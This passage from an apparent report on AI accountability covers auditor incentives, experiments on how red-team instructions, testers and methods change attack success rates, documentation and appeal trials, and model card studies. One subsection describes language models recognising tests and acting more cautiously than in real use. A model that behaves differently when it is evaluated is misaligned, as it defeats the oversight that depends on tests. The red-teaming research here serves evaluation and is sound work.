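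Buyers must also be able to rank quality on a single scale. A model card reports many measures, and *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) warns that developers can be selective about what they include in voluntary model cards and benchmark results. *Silence is Safest* (2018) points out that a firm may keep quiet when it is unsure what its audience wants. For example, the same error rate might reassure an agency but alarm a welfare organisation.

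Even buyers who care about quality may not notice when information about it is missing. *Disclosure* (Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman, 2014) cites research on films that studios released without showing them to critics first, usually because they expected bad reviews. Audiences should have been suspicious, but these films did better at first than films that critics had seen and mostly disliked, so withholding them from critics helped the studios. Claimants are even less likely than filmgoers to be suspicious when a model card is missing, since few will ever look for one.

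Claimants are unlikely to pay for the missing information themselves. Loewenstein and colleagues describe information as close to a public good, which markets undersupply because people can benefit from it without paying. An independent test costing $50,000 would cost far less than the claimants' combined loss of $1.2 million, but no single claimant with $3,000 at stake would buy it.

A developer's rivals may also read its disclosures. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has verified evidence of a dangerous capability. A warning lets others prepare their defences, but a competitor may also infer from it that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own work. Laboratories with a more valuable lead lose more from this, so they withhold warnings more often. Rewarding warnings produces more of them, but it also makes the competitor more likely to speed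 up in response to each one.

In Ding's model, the laboratory has a reason to issue a warning because it would suffer in the accident too. Its return from a warning equals its own potential loss multiplied by the reduction in risk, plus any outside reward. If the whole loss fell on outsiders and nobody offered a reward, that return would be zero and the laboratory would stay silent. The developer of the benefits model is roughly in this position unless claimants can sue it or the agency makes error rates a condition of the contract.

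### What a paid auditor stands to gain

Like a clean test, a clean audit opinion is evidence, and its strength depends on how often the auditor would clear a harmful system. Suppose a strict auditor clears 95% of sound systems and 20% of harmful ones. A clean opinion then cuts the odds of harm to about a fifth of their earlier value (0.20/0.95). If a lenient auditor clears 95% of sound systems and 90% of harmful ones, a clean opinion leaves the odds at about 95% of that value (0.90/0.95).

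When the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor can profit from being lenient. Suppose the developer of the benefits model hires an auditor who makes a profit of $50,000 a year from the work and hopes to keep it for five more years, earning $250,000 in total. The fee does not depend on the findings, but reporting the 400 wrongful refusals raises the chance of losing the client from 10% to 70%. Reporting them therefore costs the auditor an expected 60% of $250,000, or $150,000.

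Hiding the errors is also risky. If exposure would cost the auditor $1 million in fines and lost clients, an auditor who cared only about money would report the errors if the chance of exposure was above 15%. In general, honesty pays when

V < d × L

where V is the expected value of the future work that an honest report would put at risk, d is the chance that someone exposes a dishonest one, and L is what the auditor would then lose. Many auditors care about more than money, which makes them more honest than this model predicts. But when the victims are scattered outsiders, d could easily be below 15%.

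Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed fee does not solve the problem, because the auditor may still expect future work to depend on a favourable result. They also recommend that audit firms avoid relying heavily on any one client. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, but there are so few frontier AI companies that their auditors may struggle to stay below it.

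Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest, since the companies that issue bonds choose and pay the agencies that rate them. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2009) model this market in *The Credit Ratings Game* and find that agencies inflate ratings more when more investors take them at face value, and when the agencies expect less damage to their reputation. Wary investors can refuse to buy a bond, but a benefits claimant has no such choice when a badly audited model is used to decide her claim.

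Competition between auditors may not help. If each auditor has a 30% chance of clearing a harmful model through honest error, a company that commissions three independent audits and publishes only the best has a 66% chance of getting a clean opinion (1 − 0.7³). Bolton and colleagues find that, in their model, this kind of shopping makes two rating agencies less efficient than one. They recommend that clients pay before learning the proposed rating and that every rating be made public. For AI, the second rule would mean publishing every audit, including the unfavorable ones.

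Reputation is also an uncertain safeguard. Dranove and Jin describe vehicle inspectors who attract customers with a reputation for passing vehicles easily. They also cite research suggesting that disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire, because advisers may then feel freer to exaggerate while their clients fail to discount the advice enough. An audit card that states who paid the auditor therefore helps a careful reader, but it leaves the auditor's incentive in place and might even strengthen it.

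### Other ways to pay for audits

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to having the audited company pay. For the benefits model, they might work like this:

| Who pays | How it might work | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | The developer's insurer commissions an audit before setting the premium. | The insurer ignores losses that it would never have to cover. |
| A fund run by a regulator | The regulator assigns an auditor and pays the bill. | The regulator lacks the money or expertise to choose well. |
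| Business customers in high-stakes or regulated sectors | Agencies that use the model share the cost. | The agencies would also rather not hear about wrongful refusals. |
| The industry, through a levy | Every developer contributes, and a separate body hires the auditors. | Developers gain influence over that body. |
| A mixture | A levy pays for basic audits, and insurers pay for more detailed ones. | Each payer leaves the awkward questions to the other. |

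Brundage and colleagues think audits paid for by insurers or regulators deserve particular attention. An insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk, so it wants an accurate audit. This incentive works well for harms that lead to successful claims against the developer. But if the 400 claimants have no practical way to sue, their losses will not affect the premium, and the insurer has no more reason than the developer to look for them. A regulator's fund seems better suited to such harms because it does not depend on anyone's liability.

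Brundage and colleagues do not recommend any one way of paying auditors, because there is little evidence on how the alternatives perform. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) did test reformed auditor incentives in a field trial in India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Auditors would still depend on companies for access if someone else paid them, so an evaluator funded by charity may soften a report to avoid being denied access to the next AI model.

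What the auditor is paid for also matters. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which AI companies must use private regulators that the government helps to fund. If the government pays a flat amount per company and cannot tell careful regulators from careless ones, careless regulators make more profit because they spend less. Paying a bounty for each violation also fails to reward careful regulators. Companies behave well when they see that a regulator is careful, so that regulator finds no violations and earns no bounties.

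Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless they miss unsafe behaviour they should have found. To discover what they missed, the government must re-examine some of their work. In the benefits example, suppose the government repeated one audit in five and always detected a concealed problem. The chance of exposure would then be at least 20%, and the auditor who stood to lose $150,000 by being honest would do better to report the 400 refusals.

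## Controlled tests of red-teaming

If two teams test the same benefits model and one finds three times as many wrongful refusals as the other, the difference must come from the instructions, the testers, the method, the scoring or luck. Experiments that vary one of these at a time can show how much a red-team result depends on how the test was run rather than on the model.

### How instructions change the result

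Feffer's 2024 survey of early exercises found that companies often gave testers only broad instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the wording matters. It collects 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. Their instructions differed in thirteen ways, including length and how precisely they named the harm. One exercise simply asked people to "make the AI behave badly", while some automated methods used instructions of more than 500 words.

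The researchers then took five real sets of instructions, from Anthropic, Meta, the South Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. A language model rewrote each set nine times, to target harm to people's autonomy, bodies or minds at three levels of detail, which gave 45 sets in total. For bodily harm, the broadest version named physical harm in general, the next named loss of life, and the most specific named instructions for making the poison ricin.

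The same language model followed each set to write 100 attacks, and an automated method refined them against the target model. There were 22,500 attacks across five open-weight target models, and 20,812 of them produced usable results. Another model scored each response on a ten-point scale, and a score of six or more counted as a success.

| What varied in the instructions | Attack success rate |
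|---|---|
| How precisely they named the harm | Broad 18.3%, intermediate 16.1%, specific 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples of the behaviour sought | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| A definition of the harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

Examples made the largest difference, at 7.3 percentage points. Attacks succeeded less often with definitions, perhaps because definitions made them easier for the targets to recognise and refuse. But the researchers set only the kind of harm and the level of detail, while examples and definitions came with the original templates. Those two comparisons therefore rest on five templates, and other differences between the templates could explain the gaps. The effect of length is also uncertain. Once the analysis adjusted for the other differences, short instructions did better than long ones, and medium ones still did worst.

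As instructions became more specific, success rates moved in different directions for different harms, which the averages for level of detail don't show. Success fell from 19.2% to 15.3% for harm to autonomy and from 14.6% to 12.5% for physical harm. For psychological harm it fell from 20.7% to 16.0%, then rose to 22.7%. Against GLM-5.2, the largest target, broad instructions about physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time and the most specific ones 5.3%. Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a notorious danger triggers refusals that a vaguer request avoids. A team told to look only for ricin recipes could therefore rate the same model as safer than a team told to look for any physical harm would.

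The kind of harm a team looked for mattered almost as much as which of the five models it attacked. Changing the kind of harm typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model. From a starting success rate of 17%, an increase of that size would bring the rate to about 20% for the kind of harm and 21% for the target model. Still, the instructions, kind of harm and target model together explained only about 10% of the variation in outcomes.

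The main patterns held when a stronger, proprietary model wrote the attacks, and again when that model was the target. However, the attackers were all simulated, and the effects on people could be larger, smaller or reversed. Language models are so sensitive to wording that the researchers considered some effect almost certain from the start. A human tester might ignore a poor instruction, ask the organiser what it meant or rely on experience. The researchers hope that others will run the experiment with human testers.

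Until someone does, an agency comparing vendors should ask for the red team's instructions as well as the score. If examples have the effect they appeared to have here, two equally safe models could score 14% and 22% because only one red team had seen examples. Feffer and colleagues recommend that developers publish their instructions, or describe them where the exact text could help an attacker.

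### Three ways of testing the same application

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compared different kinds of test in a pilot. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven applications, each a chatbot for at least one of three tasks: discussing television series without revealing the plot, planning meals around people's diets, or planning trips.

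The tasks were harmless stand-ins for more serious risks. Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024) explain in *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* that a plot twist stood for dangerous information, such as details of biological materials. A meal that ignored someone's allergy stood for worse performance for some groups, and an impossible itinerary stood for confidently stated falsehoods.

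Every application went through three kinds of testing. Testers used fixed prompts to check whether it worked as claimed. Red-teamers then tried to break its safeguards. In the third, which NIST calls field testing, people used the application for ordinary purposes, to show how often they would run into problems without looking for them.

The full NIST (2025) report gives example scores for three applications. The scores run from 0 to 10, and a higher score means a greater risk that the application does not work properly or reliably.

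| Application | Fixed prompts | Red-teaming | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing scores between applications because each had a different task, but the differences within each row are still informative. The travel planner's score was four times as high under red-teaming as on fixed prompts, while the meal planner scored worst on fixed prompts and best in ordinary use. NIST takes the highest, or worst, of the three scores as the application's overall score, and this came from a different mode for each application. Without the fixed prompts, the meal planner's overall score would have been 3.39 instead of 6.30, and without ordinary use, the television guide's would have been 3.55 instead of 4.29.

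*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) offers several explanations for the meal planner's scores. Users may have missed problems that trained annotators noticed, the application may have performed poorly on single scripted questions, or the script may not have resembled the way people plan meals. The last explanation has some support, because the script's eight prompts all concerned hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, with complications such as a nut allergy, coeliac disease or a $50 budget.

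Part of the disagreement comes from how NIST calculated the scores. Only annotators judged the fixed prompts, but the scores for the other two modes also included the testers' opinions, which were usually more favourable. On the annotators' judgements alone, the meal planner would have scored 6.30, 3.74 and 3.56, which is still a large gap.

The samples are also small. Greenberg and colleagues had opinions from 51 red-teamers and 19 ordinary users, along with 196 annotated sessions, and they calculated no margins of error. The travel planner's 2.88 and 2.36 could easily differ by chance. In 111 of the 741 judgements they made before a calibration step, the annotators said they could not tell whether an application had broken one of its rules.

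The benefits agency could come closest to field testing by running the model on real claims while caseworkers decide every case without seeing its answers. The agency could then compare the two sets of decisions without any household losing money. It could not rely on the claimants' opinions, since an eligible person who receives a convincing refusal may believe it.

### People and automated attackers

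Automated attacks can outperform manual ones when success is easy to recognise. The security company Dreadnode runs Crucible, a website where people try to solve puzzles by breaking language models' defences. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 of these puzzles. Users who automated at least some of their work on a puzzle solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand. On some puzzles that called for creativity, however, successful manual users were often about five times faster.

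Persistence mattered a great deal, which gives automation an advantage. Fewer than 2% of individual attempts worked, but users eventually solved 49% of the puzzles they tried.

Users chose their own methods, so this was not an experiment. Someone able to write an attack program is probably more skilled and determined than the average visitor. The labels may also have exaggerated the gap. The first stage of classification labelled sessions of more than 1,000 requests as automated and those of ten or fewer as manual, so people who gave up quickly would mostly have been labelled manual.

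Crucible's software can immediately verify that someone has solved a puzzle, but there is no such check for a wrongful refusal. The advantage that Mulla and colleagues found may therefore be much smaller for harms that require human judgement to identify.

A comparison from ordinary computer security shows why a team might want both human and automated testers. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) set an AI agent called ARTEMIS and human professionals to look for weaknesses in computer systems, not in an AI model. 80% of the professionals found a flaw that would let an intruder run programs on a Windows machine. ARTEMIS struggled with the graphical interface and found this flaw only when the researchers gave it hints. None of the professionals found a flaw in an old server, because their browsers refused to load its web page, but ARTEMIS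 found it using text commands.

### Who the testers are

People may disagree about whether an output is harmful, especially when it insults a group that only some of them belong to. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) tested this with 313 participants, of whom 225 attacked a proprietary language model and 286 rated the results (many did both). The participants produced 8,360 conversations. For attacks involving hate speech or stereotypes, the researchers normally chose raters from the group under attack, but also gave some conversations to outsiders for comparison. Group members alone rated 59% of the conversations from these attacks, outsiders alone rated 24%, and both rated 17%.

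Weidinger and colleagues found that matching raters to the targeted group made the ratings more sensitive to harm. In its summary of the evidence from such matching, *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) reports that members of the targeted group rated the same conversation as more harmful than other people did. A majority vote could hide that difference. In STAR, when two raters were at least two points apart on a four-point scale, a third read both explanations before giving another rating, and the researchers kept all three ratings.

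A higher harm rating is not necessarily more accurate, and group membership may not be its cause. *Just a strange pic* (2025) found that women gave AI-generated images higher harm scores than men did. The difference remained when the researchers excluded 350 pairs of images with sexual or gender-related content to check whether women were reacting to depictions of women. In *PluriHarms* (2026), people who had seen more abuse online tended to give higher harm ratings, while men and people who were more educated or more liberal tended to give lower ones. Recruiting by gender or race alone could still produce a panel whose members had little experience of the harm.

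*Just a strange pic* found that raters were more consistent when they judged harm to themselves than when they judged harm to others. If the same is true of other AI systems, a panel without affected people has to judge harm to others, which is the less consistent kind of judgement.

These results concern how people rate harmful outputs, not how well they find them. A benefits claimant's eligibility depends on the law, so a caseworker and a fruit picker should reach the same answer from the same file. The fruit picker may be more useful earlier, in suggesting which claims to test. For hate speech, members of the targeted group can help both find and rate harmful outputs, although the work may distress them.

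### When a model recognises a test

A test is useful only if the model behaves as it would in real use. Language models can pick up signs that a task is artificial, such as an implausible company name or a question from a well-known test set. A model might then act more cautiously than it would with an ordinary user. It could do this without intending to deceive, since training could have taught it to respond differently to material that looks like a test.

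More testing cannot correct the problem. Suppose a benefits system used a language model to read claimants' letters, and wrongly refused 1% of eligible claimants in tests but 6% in real use. Running 10,000 test claims instead of 300 would only estimate the 1% more precisely, without revealing the higher rate in real use. The clean-result calculations in the previous section would fail for the same reason. A simpler model that turns a few figures into a score is less prone to this problem because it receives little information that could distinguish a tester from a claimant.

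Researchers can test whether a model's behavior depends on who is asking or why by giving it the same task twice and changing only a clue about one of these. In an August 2026 experiment, Transluce varied the user's apparent identity and found only small effects on average. A small average could still hide a large change on a few dangerous tasks, which matter most to a red team.

Researchers can also search a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. These signs don't prove that the model behaved well because it was being tested, since a model can suspect a test without acting on the suspicion. Researchers could compare runs with and without these signs, but only if there are enough of both. A model may also suspect a test in a run without these signs, since the newer models in Transluce's experiment gave no sign in their reasoning of having recognised a user.

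Real files with the names removed would give a model fewer clues that it was being tested than invented files would. The agency could also mix test claims in with ordinary work, as long as it kept them out of the payment system. With either measure, the model might still be able to tell test claims from real ones.

### From failures in a test to harm in use

Even if a model behaved identically in tests and in use, testers might look for the wrong failures. Weidinger and colleagues compared the subjects of 11,626 conversations from three red-team exercises (STAR, one by Anthropic and one at DEF CON) with those of 3,165 real conversations in which users had flagged undesired behaviour by an AI system. A group concerned with advice and recommendations contained about 30% of the flagged conversations but fewer than 1% of the red-team ones. Groups concerned with racism, gender bias and demographic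 hatred made up about half of the STAR conversations and 6% of the flagged ones.

The mix of failures in a red-team report is clearly a poor guide to the mix that users will report later. The red teams may still have chosen well. STAR's instructions directed people towards stereotypes and hate speech, and a rare but serious harm can deserve more attention than a common annoyance. Users also flagged refusals and faulty code, which may have harmed nobody.

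*Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (2026) followed a set of chatbots from testing into use, drawing on more than 17,000 messages. The teachers who built the chatbots had tested 91% of the kinds of legitimate use that later appeared, but only 26% of the kinds of misuse. Some users got a chatbot to give answers it was supposed to withhold. In 92% of those failures, the chatbot's instructions already forbade giving the answers, so the teachers had foreseen the problem but had not tried hard enough to break their own rule.

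Both comparisons depend on what users typed or flagged, so neither can measure harm to people who never used the system. A claimant whose application goes through a screening model has no conversation to flag, and the person in a deepfake does not appear in the log as a complainant. The other experiments are even further from measuring harm. Feffer and colleagues scored the text of responses but not what people did with them, and NIST's pilot cannot establish how well a model's disclosure of television spoilers predicts its disclosure of dangerous information.

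To find out whether test failures match later harm to outsiders, researchers would have to record the failures before release and then trace what happened to real people. At the benefits agency, they could reopen a random sample of refusals from the groups the red team had identified as at risk, and another from everyone else. The second sample would be essential because the red team varied only the timing of people's income, so it could not have discovered that seasonal workers who had recently moved fared worst. The researchers would then need to ask the people wrongly refused whether they had lost money, gone into debt or been evicted.

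## Controlled tests of documentation, auditor pay and appeals

A datasheet or an appeal form helps a benefits claimant only if someone acts differently because of it. Researchers have tested whether measures like these change the behavior of engineers planning a project, people downloading models, pollution auditors and social media users.

### Engineers with and without a datasheet

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, asked 23 people working in or studying machine learning to plan a project for a jewellery chain. The chain wanted software that would find faces in security footage, then recognise repeat thieves and predict suspicious behaviour. Everyone received the same brief and the same 171 photographs, which Boyd had chosen so that 71% showed men and 89% showed people who looked white. Eleven people, picked at random, also received a datasheet stating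 that the data leaned white and male, and that the people pictured had not necessarily consented to having their photographs published.

Participants worked for about 25 minutes, thinking aloud. Boyd then interviewed them, starting with general questions about their plans and ending with a direct one about ethical or legal problems.

| When participants first raised an ethical problem | With a datasheet | Without |
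|---|---|---|
| While working, unprompted | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the question about ethics | 1 | 3 |
| In answer to that question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

If datasheets made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap this large in their favour, before any prompting, about 15% of the time. What participants were looking at when they raised problems is better evidence that datasheets helped. Four of the seven raised their first problem while reading the datasheet, and the only person who never raised any was also the only one who had not read it. Another participant skimmed much of the document, joking "don't care", then read that nobody had analysed the project's effects on the people pictured and said, "Now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable."

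A standing question at project meetings would take less work than a document and might be nearly as effective. The table shows that everyone but the non-reader could name a problem when Boyd asked. Boyd suspects that people would soon get used to answering no, and suggests asking at irregular intervals. Some engineers without a datasheet may have noticed a problem but kept quiet because they thought it irrelevant to the task, which would not help the people in the photographs.

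Boyd ran the sessions in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when racial bias may have been unusually prominent in people's minds. The datasheet also described the main flaw outright. A datasheet would not give such help to an engineer at the benefits agency's supplier if its author had not noticed that someone had deleted the files of seasonal workers. Noticing a flaw also did not settle what to do about it. Four participants, all with datasheets, considered finding a different dataset. One of them also considered digitally darkening photographs of light-skinned people but decided against it, while a participant without a datasheet looked for software to do that. Boyd did not follow participants through to building a system.

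### Detailed model cards and downloads

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, ran their experiment on Hugging Face, with real users choosing models. In November 2022 one of the researchers, who worked for the site, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. Each new card was roughly 600 words long and took about 40 minutes to write. The team compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the change, and did the same for 92 similar models whose cards it left alone. Subtracting the second group's change in downloads from the first group's removes any rise or fall that affected the whole site.

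The results differed between two batches. Downloads of the first 26 models rose by 2.2%, about the same as the 2.4% rise for the comparison models. Downloads of the other 16, which got their cards a week later, rose by 29% (95% interval 10.6% to 47.5%), with no significant change in the comparison group. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday hid an effect in the first batch. That explanation is weak, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November, within three weeks of both uploads. The second batch was also so small that a surge of interest in a few models could have lifted its average. Liang and colleagues call for larger randomised studies.

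Even a reliable rise in downloads would show only that models with cards attract more attention. Suppose the card for the benefits model reports that the model wrongly refuses a quarter of seasonal workers who have recently moved. An agency that reads this and chooses another model has used the card as intended, but the benefits model gets one fewer download. A second agency may download the model because the card has clear installation instructions, without looking at the error rates. Download counts also don't measure how much a model is used, since one download can lead to 20,000 decisions or to none.

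The experiment also didn't vary how candid the cards were, only whether a model had a detailed one, so it can't settle whether buyers reward developers for admitting faults, as Mitchell and colleagues hoped. A better test would show agencies the same card with and without error rates for each group, then record which model they bought and which claims they kept for caseworkers.

### Changing who pays the auditor

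The trial by Duflo and colleagues in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how an audit reform affected the harm itself, in this case pollution. It studied industrial plants, most of them textile factories, not AI. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year. Regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. The researchers worked with the state regulator to randomly assign about half of 473 plants to different rules for two years.

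| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | Random assignment |
| Payment | The plant pays about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) | A central fund pays a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Independent engineers repeat a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

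A proper audit of a textile plant cost an estimated 40,000 rupees, so auditors who charged the usual, lower price were probably skipping some measurements.

Under the usual system, auditors reported about 85% of readings as within the legal limit. When independent engineers measured the same pollutants at the same plants, they found about 56% within it. Roughly 29 readings in every 100 were falsely reported as within the limit. The reform cut this to about five in 100, a fall of around 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants in the reformed group. This makes it unlikely that the reform simply attracted more honest firms.

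About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants. Most of the drop was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Several extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

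The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. These plants probably cut pollution because an honest report now exposed them to severe penalties. When the regulator found a plant polluting at more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off the plant's utilities. For plants less than 50% over the limit, the figure was under 10%.

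Because the plants received the reforms as a package, the trial cannot show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses mattered, but the trial had no comparison group that received the other reforms without them. Two years may also be too short to tell whether the engineers who repeated the readings could eventually start colluding with the auditors.

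### What would have to hold for AI audits

Duflo and colleagues think the conflict of interest exists wherever companies choose and pay their auditors, but they warn that the effect may differ in size in other industries. For AI, the benefit of changing who pays auditors depends largely on whether dishonesty is the main problem. The Gujarat auditors knew how to sample wastewater but often didn't do it. An AI auditor who can only send inputs to a model may miss the wrongful refusals even when trying hard to find them, and changing who pays the auditor would not help with that.

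The reform also relied on measurements that a second team could repeat. Each pollutant had a standard test and usually a numerical limit, and the typical repeat reading came ten days after the first. This approach would suit the benefits model well, because a second set of caseworkers could decide the same 300 refusals under the same law. The developer could also preserve the exact version of the model, whereas a factory's wastewater can change between readings. The approach would suit a chatbot less well, because two honest auditors may disagree about whether an answer is harmful. Paying them for agreement could then lead them to give the conventional verdict.

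Random assignment requires many auditors and many similar clients. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year and hundreds of similar plants. The market for auditing benefits or hiring software could eventually meet these conditions, but there are only a few frontier AI developers, and auditors need a long time to understand their systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when a client is complicated. In AI, that would bring back some of the familiarity between auditor and client that random assignment is meant to prevent.

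Plants in both groups also knew when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls that day. An AI company could likewise give the auditor a version of its model that behaves better than the one in use. Unannounced checks would therefore have to use records of real decisions, and someone would need the legal power to demand those records. Even in Gujarat, where a plant could lose its electricity for not filing an audit, about 30% of plants filed none in a given year.

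Penalties are probably the hardest condition to meet. The Gujarat regulator already punished heavy polluters, so more truthful reports made heavy polluting more likely to be punished. If a regulator learned of the 400 wrongful refusals but could neither fine the agency nor order it to repay claimants, an honest audit would expose the harm, but the harm might continue. The incentive model behind auditor pay predicts that auditors will be more honest under the Gujarat rules, and the trial supports this, which is a good reason to try those rules on narrow, repeatable audits of AI systems. There is much less reason to expect better audits alone to reduce harm.

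### Whether appeals feel fair, and whom they help

*At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports a large online experiment on automated decisions to remove social media content. The experiment compared several forms of appeal with no appeal. Participants rated how fair, accountable and trustworthy the decision was and how much control they felt they had. None of the appeal designs improved any of these ratings.

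*AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023) points out that the cases in the experiment were hypothetical and that participants always lost, whatever they wrote. The experiment therefore tested whether people value the chance to argue even when they are certain to lose, and it doesn't show that appeals are pointless. A claimant who recovers $3,000 might rate the same form quite differently.

The appeals that participants wrote may be more useful than the ratings. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people contested the decision itself, the system's inconsistency, the use of automation and the aim of moderating content. Even a well-designed form can't resolve the last three objections if it only reopens one decision.

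For four months in 2022, Atreja and colleagues ran an experiment in a picture-sharing community on Reddit with more than 29 million users. They randomly split 880 banned users who appealed into two groups. Appeals from 438 of them went straight to the volunteer moderators, as usual. The other 442 first had to fill in a form about the rule they had broken and how they might behave in future, which typically took about five minutes. Human moderators handled the appeals in both groups, so the experiment did not test appeals against an AI system.

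Only 131 of the 442 completed the form, which cut the moderators' queue by 70%. Moderators still granted 42 appeals in this group, compared with 48 in the other. They replied to 80% of the appeals they saw from this group and 60% from the other. Most people who had sent abusive messages gave up. Atreja and colleagues conclude that the form mainly deterred insincere appeals.

About 11% of appeals succeeded under the usual process and 9.5% with the form. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a gain of 2.5 percentage points to a loss of 5.5, so the form could have prevented as many as half of the appeals that would otherwise have succeeded. Success also depended partly on persuading moderators that the user now understood the rules. That is different from showing that the ban was a mistake, because an eligible claimant has no misconduct to reflect on.

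The researchers did not collect demographic information, and they acknowledge that people whose first language wasn't English may have found the form harder. If the benefits agency adopted a similar form, it should check who abandons it, because its figures would not otherwise distinguish a fruit picker who gave up during the harvest from someone who never had a case.

### Measuring harm with and without a practice

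Of these five experiments, only the Gujarat trial measured something that affects outsiders, and it measured emissions rather than illness among the neighbours. Boyd counted remarks, Liang and colleagues counted downloads, and the two studies of appeals recorded opinions, workload and decisions about people who used the platform. None of the experiments tested whether any of the five practices changed how much harm an AI system did to outsiders.

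A trial that did so for benefits models would have to randomise whole agencies, because each agency uses one model to decide all its claims. Some agencies would receive, for example, an independent audit this year and others next year. If there were too few auditors to cover every agency at once, a lottery would be a fair way to choose which went first. Caseworkers would then decide a random sample of each agency's claims again, without knowing which group the agency was in, and the researchers would compare wrongful refusals, repayments and debts between the two groups.

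Researchers would need about 2,000 independent eligible claims in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrongful refusals from 2.3% to 1.15% of eligible claims. Claims processed by the same model are not independent, because they share its faults, so the trial would need many agencies and considerably more claims. It would also uncover wrongful refusals at agencies still waiting for an audit, so the researchers would have to arrange beforehand for those agencies to reopen the cases and pay what they owed as soon as the measurements were complete.

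## What developers actually publish: studies of model cards and provenance records

Researchers have done many more studies of what developers already publish than trials that randomise whole agencies, because counting what is published takes weeks and needs nobody's permission, while a trial would take years. They list the fields a good document should contain, collect some documents, mark each field as filled or empty, and count the empty ones.

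A count like this doesn't show whether an entry is true. Suppose developers A, B and C each write the caveats section of a card for the same benefits model. A writes that "results may vary between groups". B reports that the model wrongly refuses 25% of seasonal workers who have recently moved. C reports 2% for the same workers, because C treated the agency's old decisions as correct. A keyword search would count all three sections as filled. A careful reader would notice that A is vague, but would have to retest the model to learn that C is wrong.

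### The baseline from 2022

Liang and colleagues, who ran the download experiment, also counted the sections in 32,111 model cards. They took the cards from Hugging Face in October 2022, when the site hosted 74,970 models. Fewer than half of the models had a card, but those that did accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Software identified the sections by keyword, so a mention of CO2, for example, counted as an environmental section.

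| Section | All cards | Cards of the most downloaded models (top 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers were far more likely to describe how they had trained a model than how well it worked or where it failed. Even the sections they filled in often had little that would help an outsider. In the top 100, 89% of the limitations sections contained a disclaimer, such as "not intended for production". Across all cards, 27% of the limitations sections discussed limits of the model itself, so about one card in 20 did so. Evaluation sections tended to give one average for a whole test set. A similar average hid the 25% error rate among seasonal workers who had moved.

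### Two scorecards that disagree

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 cards from the same site and graded each topic as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, test metrics and computing needs. About 65% covered safety evaluation and about 60% covered bias, though often superficially. The sample and topics differ too much from those studied in 2022 to show whether documentation has improved.

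The 100 cards used 947 different section names, including 97 for information on how to use the model. An agency comparing ten models might have to look for the same fact under ten different headings. A program that searched for only one of those headings would record the fact as missing from the other nine cards.

Mamirov and colleagues also reviewed the documentation of five frontier models and found that each developer emphasised something different. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety evaluations, for instance, while Meta highlighted Llama 4's environmental footprint. To compare developers, the researchers devised a 100-point scorecard and applied it to 50 models, including many from smaller companies.

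| Part of the scorecard | Points |
|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | 25 |
| Critical risks, such as weapons and cyber-attacks | 20 |
| Training data | 15 |
| Model details | 15 |
| Intended use | 10 |
| Inputs and outputs | 6 |
| Hardware, software and energy use | 5 |
| Risk mitigation | 4 |

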